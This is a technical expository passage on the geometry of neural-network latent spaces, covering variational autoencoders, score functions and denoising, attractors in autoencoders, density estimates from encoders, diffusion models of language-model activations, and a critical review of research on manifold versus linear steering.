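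### How variational autoencoders fill the gaps

During training, an ordinary autoencoder decodes only the codes of its training examples, so its loss doesn't constrain the output anywhere else. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also trains its decoder on points around each code. Its encoder gives every input a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The decoder receives z = μ + sε, where ε is random Gaussian noise, and has to rebuild the input from any point in the resulting cloud.

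The encoder could escape the noise by making s tiny or by moving the means very far apart. A penalty discourages both. For each coordinate it is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is zero when the code has exactly that distribution.

Suppose the data consist of one black pixel (0) and one white pixel (1), with means at −1 and 1. The decoder with the lowest squared error outputs the probability that z came from the white pixel, 1/(1 + exp(−2z/s²)). With s = 1, the output rises gradually, from 0.5 at z = 0 to 0.73 at 0.5 and 0.88 at 1. With s = 0.1, it jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a few hundredths of z = 0. The penalty is 0.5 per pixel in the first case and 2.31 in the second, so it pushes training towards the gradual version. That version loses detail, since even at its own mean the white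 pixel is decoded as light grey (0.88).

Noise therefore makes the output change gradually, but it doesn't guarantee plausible results. In this example, the output passes through grey, which doesn't appear in the data. With real photographs, an intermediate code decodes to a realistic picture only if the decoder has learned enough from pictures with nearby codes.

Modern image generators use a much weaker version of this method. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, engineers usually scale the KL penalty down by several orders of magnitude, because at full strength it severely degrades the reconstructions. The blog post argues that the weakened penalty mainly limits outliers and the overall scale of the codes, and that it doesn't make the latent space Gaussian, contrary to common belief. Even in a VAE trained with the full penalty, the post notes, the codes rarely form a Gaussian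 cloud overall.

Squared error also causes blur, because fine texture accounts for little of the total variation in an image. Engineers therefore add a perceptual loss, which usually compares the original and the reconstruction using the features of another trained network. They also add an adversarial loss, which rewards reconstructions that a separate network can't tell from real images.

The codes in these systems keep the layout of the picture. A 256 × 256 image might become a 32 × 32 grid with eight numbers at each position, which is 24 times fewer numbers than the original has. The blog post calls such codes "advanced pixels". Averaging the grids for two faces and decoding the result should therefore give something more like a double exposure than a blended face. Older VAEs that compress a whole image into one vector are better suited to changing an image's high-level content.

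### Why a circle doesn't fit a one-dimensional code

Some codes can't be smooth everywhere and still give every input a different code, whatever the training method. Suppose the data are photographs of a statue from every angle around it, which form a circle, and the autoencoder's code is a single number. Let g(θ) be the code at angle θ minus the code at the opposite angle, θ + 180°. Half a turn later, the two codes have swapped places, so g has changed sign. If the encoder is continuous, g must be zero at some angle in between, so two opposite views share a code.

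The decoder then gives both points the same output. If the circle has a radius of 1, the points are 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) describes the general case. If the code has only as many coordinates as a closed manifold has dimensions, the autoencoder's worst-case error on that manifold can't fall below some positive minimum. This also applies to a sphere with a two-number code.

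They also show that the average error can be as small as one likes. An autoencoder can cut the unit circle and lay it out along a line, with codes from 0 to 1. To stay continuous, the encoder has to run back from 1 to 0 within a short arc at the cut. If the arc is 1% of the circle, the code changes 99 times faster there than elsewhere. The mean squared error is at most 0.04, because no two points are more than 2 apart and only 1% of the points are affected. Training on average error can therefore narrow the tear but can't remove it. Adding a second number to the code does remove it.

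The twelve months in the earlier example don't have this problem, because the cut can go in the empty space between December and January. But if the code has fewer coordinates than the data have dimensions, the errors can't be confined to a small region. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that the worst-case error in every part of the data then can't fall below some minimum.

### Do sentences follow straight paths?

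As a language model reads a sentence, the tokens' activation vectors in a given layer trace a path. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, measured how much this path bends at each token:

cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) ), where vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ.

The angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it turns back. Their hypothesis, which comes from research on vision, is that a straighter path makes the next activation easier to predict, because the model could extend the line.

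In GPT2-XL, the average angle over 8,408 sentences fell from the early to the middle layers. An untrained copy showed no systematic change. The angle fell more in larger models and in models trained on more text, though the effect of more text levelled off beyond 100 million words. When the model continued a sentence from its first three tokens, its own text followed a straighter path than the human original. Sentences with less surprising words also tended to have straighter paths, but the correlation was at most about 0.2.

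These paths still turn sharply. The sentences that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot have average angles of roughly 100 to 130 degrees between successive steps, even in layer 20. Unrelated points in a high-dimensional space would give about 120 degrees. Successive steps share their middle point x, so their inner product is about −‖x‖², while each step has a squared length of about 2‖x‖², which makes the cosine about −1/2. If every step has length r and the angle between steps is c, predicting the next activation by extending the previous step gives an error of r√(2 − 2 cos c). At 110 degrees this is 1.64r, whereas predicting no movement gives an error of only r. Simple extrapolation in the full space would therefore work badly, although it might work along a few directions.

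Hosseini and Fedorenko point out that they did not test whether straightening causes better predictions. They also suggest another explanation: text contains slowly changing context, and activations that track it would change slowly too.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, later found the same straightening in Gemma-2-27B, where it peaked in layers 15 to 25 and weakened when they shuffled the words. They also gave the model random walks on a grid of ordinary words. With more context, the model predicted neighbouring words better and its representations followed straighter paths. But in question-and-answer prompts with worked examples, straightening appeared mainly where the prompt repeated its template, and it did not track how well the model solved the task.

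*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that the direction of one step was almost unrelated to the direction of the next in the layer it used for predictions, which is further evidence against extrapolation. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that straightening was concentrated at the last word of a sentence and that surprisal peaked just afterwards. Averaging over the whole sentence hides this pattern.

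### Why one smoothness score is not enough

Flat regions and sharp edges seem to support opposite conclusions about whether latent spaces are smooth, partly because of how smoothness is measured. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 between two activations one unit apart. It could rise steadily, or stay flat except for a jump in the middle 5% of the path.

| Score | Steady rise | Flat with a jump |
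|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the two data points | 1 | 0 |
| Largest slope | 1 | 20 |

The average slope doesn't distinguish the two cases. The slope at the data points makes the second case look smoother, but the largest slope, which is the Lipschitz constant along this path, makes it look much rougher. A classifier or language model may therefore pass a test that adds slight noise to real activations and fail one that checks points between them. Plotting the output along the whole path, as Janiak and colleagues did, shows both the flat parts and the jump.

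In steering, a small push to an activation in a flat region may have almost no effect, while a slightly larger push that crosses the region's edge may change the output completely.

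## Energy and surprise: probability models of activations

Janiak and colleagues' plots show how a language model's output changes when someone moves an activation. They don't show whether the model would ever produce the moved activation on real text. Finding that out requires fitting a probability model to real activations, and a point's energy is defined only relative to that model.

"Data sit where energy is low" can mean that activations have lower energy than arbitrary points in the space, or that they lie near the points of lowest energy. In a high-dimensional space, activations can have lower energy than arbitrary points and still lie far from the points of lowest energy.

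### Typical activations are far from the lowest-energy point

In a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, each coordinate independently has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Apart from a constant, the energy of a point h is ½‖h‖², so the origin has the lowest energy. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 2,048 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so samples lie about √2048 ≈ 45 units from the origin. Their lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and almost none are shorter than 40. Their energy averages about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 32.

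The density at the origin is e¹⁰²⁴ times higher than at a typical sample, but the region near the origin has very little volume. Compared with a thin shell at radius 45, an equally thin shell at half that radius has a density about e⁷⁶⁸ times higher but a volume about e¹⁴¹⁹ times smaller, so it contains far less probability. More generally, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gaussian Embeddings* that samples divided by the square root of the number of dimensions concentrate on a sphere of radius 1 as that number grows.

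Samples still have much lower energy than most other points. Doubling every coordinate of a typical sample raises its energy from 1,024 to 4,096. But a test that rejects only high-energy points would accept the origin, which is nothing like a real sample. It would also accept an average of many samples, such as the mean of 100, which has a length of about 4.5 and an energy of about 10. To detect unusual activations, we need to check for energies that are too low as well as too high.

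The most probable point also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the same samples only by their length, the most probable length is about 45, not 0.

### From denoising to the score function

The score function is the gradient of the log density. It doesn't depend on the total Z, which makes exact densities hard to compute, and we can get it from a network that removes noise.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a data point x and get y. The density of the noisy points is an average over the data,

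p(y) = average over x of c·exp(−(y − x)²/2σ²),

where c is a constant. Differentiating with respect to y multiplies each term by (x − y)/σ². Dividing by p(y) then gives an average over the data points that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability:

d ln p(y)/dy = (E[x | y] − y) / σ².

Here E[x | y] is the average of x given y, which is the guess with the lowest squared error. The score is therefore the best denoiser's correction divided by the noise variance.

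If the data are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the noisy points have a variance of 1.25. The best denoiser multiplies by 1/1.25 = 0.8. It moves the point 2 to 1.6, a correction of −0.4. Dividing the correction by the noise variance gives the score, −0.4/0.25 = −1.6. This matches the score at 2 of a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25, which is −2/1.25.

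Repeated denoising takes the point from 2 to 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02, and after ten rounds it is at 0.21. Every starting point converges to 0, the mode of the distribution and its lowest-energy point. This makes 0 an attractor, a point that nearby points converge to when we apply a map repeatedly. However, ten rounds of denoising would also shrink the variance of the data from 1 to about 0.01, so repeated denoising does not preserve the distribution. Langevin dynamics can draw samples from the distribution by adding fresh noise after each small step along the score.

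The score from a denoiser describes the noisy data rather than the original data. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) notes that the noisy density is smooth and positive everywhere, even when the original points are discrete or lie on a lower-dimensional set. According to *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025), a little noise is crucial for learning the score when data lie near a lower-dimensional set.

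The amount of noise also affects where the attractors are. If half the data are at −1 and half at 1, the best denoiser outputs tanh(y/σ²). With a noise variance of 0.25, repeated denoising takes every point except 0 to within 0.001 of −1 or 1. With a noise variance of 2, every point converges to 0, where there are no data.

### Repeated encoding and decoding

*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to autoencoders in general. Decoding a code z and encoding the result gives a new code f(z). The arrows from each z to its f(z) form a vector field in the latent space, and following them often leads to an attractor.

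Their main theorem requires f to be a contraction, meaning that its Jacobian norm is at most some constant L below 1 throughout a region around the fixed points (the codes that f leaves unchanged). Each round then multiplies the distance between any two codes in the region by L or less. Fumero and colleagues argue that several common practices push autoencoders towards contraction, including weight decay, narrow bottlenecks, and training with noisy or partly masked inputs.

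Under this condition, the paper's main text states that the arrows are locally proportional to the score of the code distribution. The proof in the appendix shows only that each arrow makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the score. The log density therefore rises at the start of each arrow, but the arrow may not point in the direction of steepest increase. The proof also assumes, without justification, that a code closer to the fixed points has a higher density.

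Contraction conflicts with perfect reconstruction. If an autoencoder rebuilds two different photographs exactly, encoding the results gives the same two codes, so the codes never get closer. A contraction that maps a closed region to itself also has exactly one fixed point. The theorem can therefore apply to the region around a single attractor, but not to a whole latent space with many attractors.

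We can derive an energy from the arrows only if the Jacobian of f is also symmetric. Suppose f turns the plane by 90 degrees and shrinks all lengths by a quarter. This map contracts towards the origin, but its Jacobian isn't symmetric. Its arrows always point partly in the same direction around the origin, so an energy that fell along them would fall all the way round a loop and still have to return to its starting value, which is impossible. The map can also raise the energy of the Gaussian that the first section fitted to the cat and truck photographs. It moves a point 2 units from the centre along the long diagonal to a point 1.5 units away along the short one, and the energy rises from 0.44 to 2.25 even though the new point is closer to the centre.

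The best possible denoiser always has a symmetric Jacobian. An autoencoder whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights can have one too, but most autoencoders are not guaranteed to.

### Attractors in trained autoencoders

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on three sets of small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They applied the map repeatedly, starting from training images, until it converged. They then decoded the attractors and measured the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the nearest training image. In networks with codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images, and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. Networks with larger codes reconstructed new images better, and their attractors looked less like individual training images.

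Fumero and colleagues call the first pattern "memorisation" and attribute it to narrow bottlenecks rather than overfitting. But the similarity score needs a baseline, because a blurred, average-looking digit can also be close to some training image.

They also tracked an autoencoder with 128-number codes as it trained on handwritten digits. At first, every starting point led to a single attractor. The number of distinct attractors then grew, and the number reached from training and test images levelled off when the test error did. Attractors reached from random noise took longer to settle but increasingly resembled those reached from digits. The attractors' similarity to training images was high early in training and fell later, which Fumero and colleagues describe as a move from memorisation to generalisation. When there is only one attractor, though, high similarity shows only that it resembles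 some digit, not that the network has stored the training set.

In a larger experiment, they computed 4,096 attractors of the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion, starting from random noise. Combinations of a few attractors reconstructed images in six datasets more accurately than combinations of random perpendicular directions. The attractors therefore contain some information about images, although random directions are an easy baseline to beat.

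The most practical experiment tested whether paths to attractors reveal unfamiliar images. The researchers found the attractors of 2,000 training images in an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, then scored each new image by the average distance between the points on its path and those attractors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of the images from four other collections, while a nearest-neighbour method wrongly accepted 34.5% to 100%.

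However, the comparison method was weak. It averaged distances over 2,000 neighbours, so it could hardly measure local density, and it ranked images worse than chance on two of the four collections. The result shows that the paths contain useful information, but it is not a direct test of whether the arrows follow the score.

This method needs a decoder that maps codes back to inputs, which classifiers and most self-supervised networks don't have. Fumero and colleagues suggest training a decoder for such a network, or training a separate autoencoder on its activations. They also give preliminary evidence of similar vector fields in language models.

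### An exact result for one type of autoencoder

*Distributional Autoencoders Know the Score* (Leban, NeurIPS 2025) gives a more exact link to the score. The result concerns an autoencoder whose decoder samples randomly from all the data points that share a given code. These points form a level set. Training chooses the encoder that minimizes the average squared distance between two random points on the same level set.

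Suppose each point from a round two-dimensional Gaussian is encoded as a single number. If that number is the horizontal coordinate, the average squared distance between points with the same code is 2, compared with 0.86 if it is the angle around the centre. The angle's level sets are rays from the centre, and the score at each point lies along its ray.

The general theorem relates two arrows at each point of a level set: the score and the arrow from the set's centre of mass to that point. At the optimum, their components in the directions in which the code changes are proportional, and the theorem gives the factor. In the example with rays, both components are zero.

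The theorem assumes a smooth encoder at the global optimum, but a smooth encoder can only approximate the angle, for the same reason that a one-number code failed for the statue photographs in the previous section. Leban tested the relation on two-dimensional data with known densities and reported an absolute cosine of 1.00 between the two parts. But the results list each code coordinate separately. A single coordinate changes along only one direction at each point, and any two non-zero vectors along the same line have an absolute cosine of 1. If the comparison used one coordinate at a time, the result had to be 1.

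The theorem also concerns the density of the inputs, so it doesn't imply that the codes themselves lie where a model of the latent space assigns low energy.

### Networks and theories built around an energy

Some networks, such as Hopfield networks, have an energy by design. Fumero and colleagues mention Hopfield networks as an earlier example of a neural system with attractors. In the classic version, each unit sᵢ is 1 or −1, the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), and the energy is −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units. To store the pattern (1, −1, 1), we can set each weight to the product of the two units' values in the pattern. If the network starts from (1, 1, 1), the second unit receives an input of −2, so it switches to −1. This recovers the stored pattern and lowers the energy from 1 to −3.

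Predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience, also describes a network that settles towards low energy. The energy is the sum of squared differences between each layer's activity and the next layer's prediction of it. Ordinary image classifiers and language models compute each layer once per pass instead of settling, so results about networks that settle don't automatically apply to them.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, define an energy for autoencoders. For an input x and a fixed decoder D, the energy of a code z is

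Hₓ(z) = reconstruction loss of D(z) + R(z),

where R penalises codes that are unlikely under a chosen prior distribution. Each input has its own energy function, so a good code for a cat may have high energy for a truck. Training already pushes the encoder towards codes with low Hₓ. Finding that real inputs have low-energy codes in this sense therefore shows mainly that training worked.

If both terms are surprisals, we can calculate the input's surprisal from this energy. If an input has only two possible codes, with energies of 1 and 3, its surprisal is −ln(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.87 in natural units. Free energy is the average energy of the codes minus the entropy of the distribution over them. If we always use the lower-energy code, the free energy is 1. If we use the two codes with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the average energy rises to 1.24, but the entropy is 0.37, so the free energy falls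 to 0.87. This is the lowest possible value, and it equals the input's surprisal. Minimising free energy therefore means sometimes using the higher-energy code. The usual training loss of a variational autoencoder is a free energy of this kind.

Ascárate and colleagues compare latent spaces to spin glasses, magnetic materials with disordered interactions. They scale the codes of inputs to equal length, which places them on a sphere, and measure the overlap between two codes by averaging the products of matching coordinates. In a disordered latent space, most overlaps are near zero. They add a penalty that pushes the codes into a smaller part of the sphere, which raises the overlaps.

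In an example with handwritten digits, 128-number codes were reduced to three numbers by averaging neighbouring coordinates. Clusters were visible with the penalty but not without it. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the full codes was over 90% accurate in both cases, so the codes contained class information even when no clusters were visible. Which coordinates are neighbours is also arbitrary in an ordinary variational autoencoder, because rotation doesn't change its Gaussian prior.

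Ascárate and colleagues report that the penalty improved image generation and the detection of unusual images, including photographs from a Mars rover. These results support using the penalty, but don't show that the physical analogy explains why it helps.

### Density estimates from self-supervised encoders

We may be able to get an input's density from an encoder's Jacobian even if we can't compute the density directly. Suppose 90% of the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2. To spread all of the data evenly over a line of length 1, an encoder has to map the first group to 0.9 of the line and the second to 0.1. Its slope, which is the Jacobian in one dimension, is therefore 0.9 in the first interval and 0.1 in the second, the same as the data's density in each.

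Balestriero and colleagues extend this reasoning to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). In their broad use of the term, these are networks that learn to give similar representations to different views of an input while keeping the representations of different inputs spread out. In many dimensions, the isotropic Gaussian that Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA aims for is close to an even spread over a sphere, so the encoder has to stretch regions where the data are dense. The resulting density estimate, the JEPA-SCORE, is

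Σ ln σᵢ(J),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian J, the factors by which it stretches small steps along perpendicular directions.

If the representations are Gaussian, common and rare inputs have activation vectors of nearly equal length, and so nearly equal energy. A rare photograph needn't map to a high-energy point in the latent space. The difference in density between the inputs appears in how the encoder stretches the space around them.

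On synthetic data from mixtures of Gaussians, the estimate correlated with the true log density at 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. The evidence from large image networks is qualitative. Four networks tended to rank the same ImageNet photographs as most and least probable, and pictures of galaxies scored lower than those photographs. Within classes of birds, flying birds scored higher than seated ones. But a bird against an empty sky is also a simpler picture, and the networks could agree because they all score simpler pictures higher, so their agreement doesn't prove that they have estimated the density of their training data.

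Other papers interpret such scores cautiously. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) uses them to rank inputs and notes that, for general encoders, they aren't necessarily normalised densities. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene activity in single cells and treats it as a relative measure, because the data and training don't meet the theory's assumptions. The Jacobian is also often too large for an exact calculation, according to *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026).

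Stretching can relate to density differently in other networks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that image classifiers stretch the space most near decision boundaries, where blended images are unlike real data. Treating strong stretching as a sign of high density would be wrong in such a classifier. The density estimate depends on the representations having the even spread the theory assumes, and Das and Chaudhari found that even LeJEPA networks don't fully achieve it.

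### Next-token surprisal and intrinsic dimension

Language models compute the surprisal of the next token directly. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether surprisal is related to the shape of the activations. They ran 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each through four models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each text and layer, they treated the token activations as a cloud of points and estimated its intrinsic dimension.

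Texts with higher average surprisal had higher-dimensional clouds in all four models, starting from the early layers. Shuffling the tokens of a text also raised the dimension of its cloud, which reflects how related the text's parts are. Cheng and colleagues had found that shuffling lowered the dimension, but their clouds contained only the last token of each of many texts and so reflected how much those texts differ.

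Viswanathan and colleagues start their explanation of the correlation with the unembedding. Because it is linear, the clouds of last-layer activations and token scores have similar dimensions. When the probabilities computed from the scores can vary in more directions, they tend to be spread more evenly over the tokens, so their entropy is higher. For example, if every possible set of probabilities for K tokens is equally likely, the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is 1.93 nats for 10 tokens and 3.28 for 40. In Llama-3-8B, the dimension of the scores correlated at 0.6 with the average entropy of the predictions. Over a long text, that entropy was almost equal to the average surprisal.

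The calculation is only a toy case, and the type of text could affect both quantities. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found that sentences with more nested clauses had higher surprisal in language models, so differences in grammar between texts could contribute to the correlation. The correlation is also about how many directions a cloud of activations fills, so it doesn't show that a predictable token's activation vector lies in a dense part of the cloud.

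### A diffusion model of one billion activations

A more direct approach is to fit a flexible probability model to a language model's activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream activations from web text. They used the middle layer of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each activation in the smaller Llama model has 2,048 coordinates, as in the Gaussian example above.

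Training mixes an activation h with Gaussian noise ε,

h_t = (1 − t)h + tε,

and the diffusion model learns to predict ε − h from the mixture. Subtracting t times this prediction from h_t gives an estimate of the original activation, so the model is a denoiser for every noise level. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and lowers t in small steps. Unlike repeated denoising at one noise level, this procedure can reproduce the spread of the data instead of moving every point to a mode.

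Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance. In one dimension, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In higher dimensions, it uses mean vectors and covariance matrices.

| Language model | Diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder | Real against real |
|---|---|---|---|
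| Llama1B | 0.53 | 1.99 | 0.22 |
| Llama8B | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.60 |

The last column compares two sets of real activations to show the difference that finite sampling alone produces. The sparse autoencoder had an easier task because it reconstructed real activations, while the diffusion model started from noise. The diffusion model still came closer to the real distribution, though its advantage was much smaller for Llama8B.

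The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. Data split equally between −1 and 1 have a distance of zero from a standard Gaussian, although the shapes are different. A single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score close to the floor without reproducing any clusters or curves, so a distance of 0.53 doesn't show that the diffusion model has learned them. Luo and colleagues also plotted activations along the two directions with the most variance, and the generated and real ones were hard to tell apart after about 20 denoising steps.

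In a third test, the researchers mixed each real Llama8B activation with an equal share of noise, denoised the mixture, and put the result back into the language model to see how well the model still worked. This raised the model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. However, the noisy activation and the autoencoder's short list of active directions may preserve very different amounts of information.

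For Llama1B, the researchers trained diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The loss followed the formula

0.52 + 435.1 × C⁻⁰·¹⁶⁹,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each 60-fold increase in C halves the gap to the estimated floor of 0.52. This floor is unrelated to the Fréchet distance of 0.53. It reflects the fact that nobody can recover the exact noise from a mixture.

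For the largest run, the formula gives a loss of about 0.76. If the activations were independent standard Gaussians and training sampled t evenly, the best possible loss would be π/2 ≈ 1.57 per coordinate. The diffusion model has therefore learned substantial structure, though correlations between coordinates could account for much of it. The best loss for a Gaussian with the same covariance would be a more informative baseline.

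### Denoising steered activations

Strong steering often makes a language model's text repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues mixed steered activations with an equal share of noise, then denoised them in 20 steps. They aimed to make the activations realistic again while keeping the intended change.

The tests in Llama8B used 500 random sparse autoencoder directions and vectors for three personality traits. A language model graded the text for fluency and the presence of the intended concept. With denoising, the text expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. In Llama1B, steering towards positive sentiment worked better with diffusion models trained with more compute. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

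These results suggest that some of the damage from steering comes from moving activations to places where real ones rarely occur. Part of the improvement could have a simpler cause, such as restoring the activations to their usual length. The diffusion model treats each token separately, so it can't detect an activation that is normal by itself but doesn't fit the surrounding text.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, but a low loss can also be a warning sign. In the example with independent Gaussians, the activation at the origin has half the average loss of a typical sample, so a detector that flags only high losses would miss it.

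## Interventions: does the geometry affect what a network does?

A circle of months in a network's activations could be a by-product of training that no later layer uses, like the third unit in the cat and truck example. To find out whether the network uses a structure, researchers change activations while the network runs and compare the outputs. Engels and colleagues did this with the circles of weekdays and months. Later researchers compared moving an activation along a curve with moving it in a straight line.

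### A straight line and an arc

The circle of months in the first section has a radius of 1. The midpoint of a straight line from January to May is 0.5 from the centre, and the midpoint of the line from January to July is the centre. A path along the arc stays at radius 1 and passes through every month in between.

Moving an activation off the circle doesn't always disrupt the prediction. Suppose the next layer scores each month by the inner product between the activation and that month's position. Halfway along the straight line from January to May, March scores 0.5, February and April 0.43, and January and May 0.25. March still scores highest, though its lead is half what it would be on the circle. On the line from January to July, however, January scores highest until the centre, where all the months tie, and July scores highest after it, so the prediction skips the months in between.

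If the curve winds through more dimensions, nearer months can have the same problem. In the theory section's example, the inner product of two months starts at 1 and halves with every month of separation. At the midpoint between January and May, each of them scores 0.53 and March scores only 0.25, so the prediction jumps from January to May and skips the months between.

### Fitting one curve to activations and another to outputs

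In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts asked which day comes a given number of days after another, and posed similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32.

To fit a curve to the activations, they kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and averaged all activations with the same correct answer. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, exactly through these averages. For weekdays and months, the curve forms a closed loop.

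They fitted another curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens combined. They averaged these lists for each correct answer and took the square root of every probability, which makes the straight-line distance between lists proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. The weekday outputs also formed a rough circle, because the model gave most of its remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

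They then replaced the activation with 50 points along a path from the average activation for one answer to the average for another. When the path followed the fitted curve, a method they call manifold steering, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more total probability than any single day.

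To score a path, they measured how far each output was from the nearest point q on the output curve, using

−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

and added up the 50 values. They call the total an energy, but it concerns output probabilities, not the density of activations. An output that puts half its probability on Tuesday and half on unrelated words is 0.35 away from one that is certain of Tuesday.

They also worked in the opposite direction. They started with a straight line of activations and adjusted it until the outputs followed the output curve, then measured how closely this optimised path matched the activation curve (R²). Each result in the table gives the value for the curve or optimised path first, then the value for the straight line.

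| Task | Correlation with distance along the output curve | Energy of the outputs | Match with the activation curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Two further tasks used surfaces instead of curves. The researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder and gave the model random walks of 2,048 words, from which it had to infer which words were neighbours. Distances along the fitted surfaces had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for straight-line distances. Moving an activation along one axis of the grid's surface shifted the predicted position along that axis and hardly changed it along the other.

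### What the comparison leaves open

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weak evidence because the researchers supplied the order. Suppose we assigned each of the 91 ages a random point in 64 dimensions and drew a curve through the points from youngest to oldest. Random points in so many dimensions are almost equally far apart, so each year would add about the same length to the curve. Distance along the curve would then be nearly proportional to the difference in age, and the distances along two unrelated curves made this way would have a correlation close to 1.

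The energy comparison is confounded because straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the difference could come from what was overwritten. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

The energy also doesn't directly penalise jumps. An output that stays at Monday and then switches abruptly to Friday is on the output curve nearly all the time. This may be why the weekday totals are so low, at about 0.02 per point even for the straight line. The plots of the outputs along each path are better evidence that the straight line skips days.

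A fitted curve also has more freedom than a line. The spline passes through the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so it's unsurprising that the model predicts those days there. A straight line from Monday to Friday doesn't pass through those averages. Steering in straight segments from each day's average to the next could separate the effect of passing through the averages from that of the curvature. On a circle of seven days, the middle of each segment is at 0.90 of the circle's radius, close to the arc, so the results might hardly differ from steering along the curve. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary text, this model's weekday activations form seven clusters with nothing on the arcs between them. The order of the days may therefore matter more than the exact curve that joins them.

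The optimised paths are stronger evidence, because they started from a straight line and the optimisation did not use the activation curve. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty on changes in vector length, which could itself push a path outwards. They did not use this penalty for weekdays, and the match was still 0.77. For ages the match was only 0.47, so quite different activations can produce similar outputs.

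### The car in the valley

The manifold steering paper adds measurements to the developers' demonstration with the simulated car. The network's image encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 numbers. Frames near the left wall and frames near the goal get similar vectors, so the curve of car positions bends back on itself. A linear probe recovers the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, but the straight-line distance between two vectors has a correlation of only 0.06 with distance along the output curve. A linear probe can therefore succeed even where straight-line steering fails.

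Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the optimisation here, and the optimised paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. This part of the evidence is close to circular, because the researchers computed the "output", a list of probabilities, from an activation's distances to points on the activation curve. Requiring the right probabilities therefore almost requires the activation to be on the curve. The predicted video frames don't have this problem, since the network's own decoder produces them.

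### Replications and replies

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, which shares several authors with the manifold steering paper, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's predictions for the next number had roughly the right mean and spread. Steering in a straight line changed the mean but also distorted the predicted distribution, while steering along a fitted spline kept it closer to the intended shape.

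An independent blog post, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, reproduced this contrast in May 2026. The straight path widened the distribution as its mean moved, and the curved path mostly did not. The post also found two problems that do not affect the steering result. The size of one result about linear probes could not be reproduced, even with the original code, and a reported drop in dimension at the final layer disappeared when a different algorithm trained the probes.

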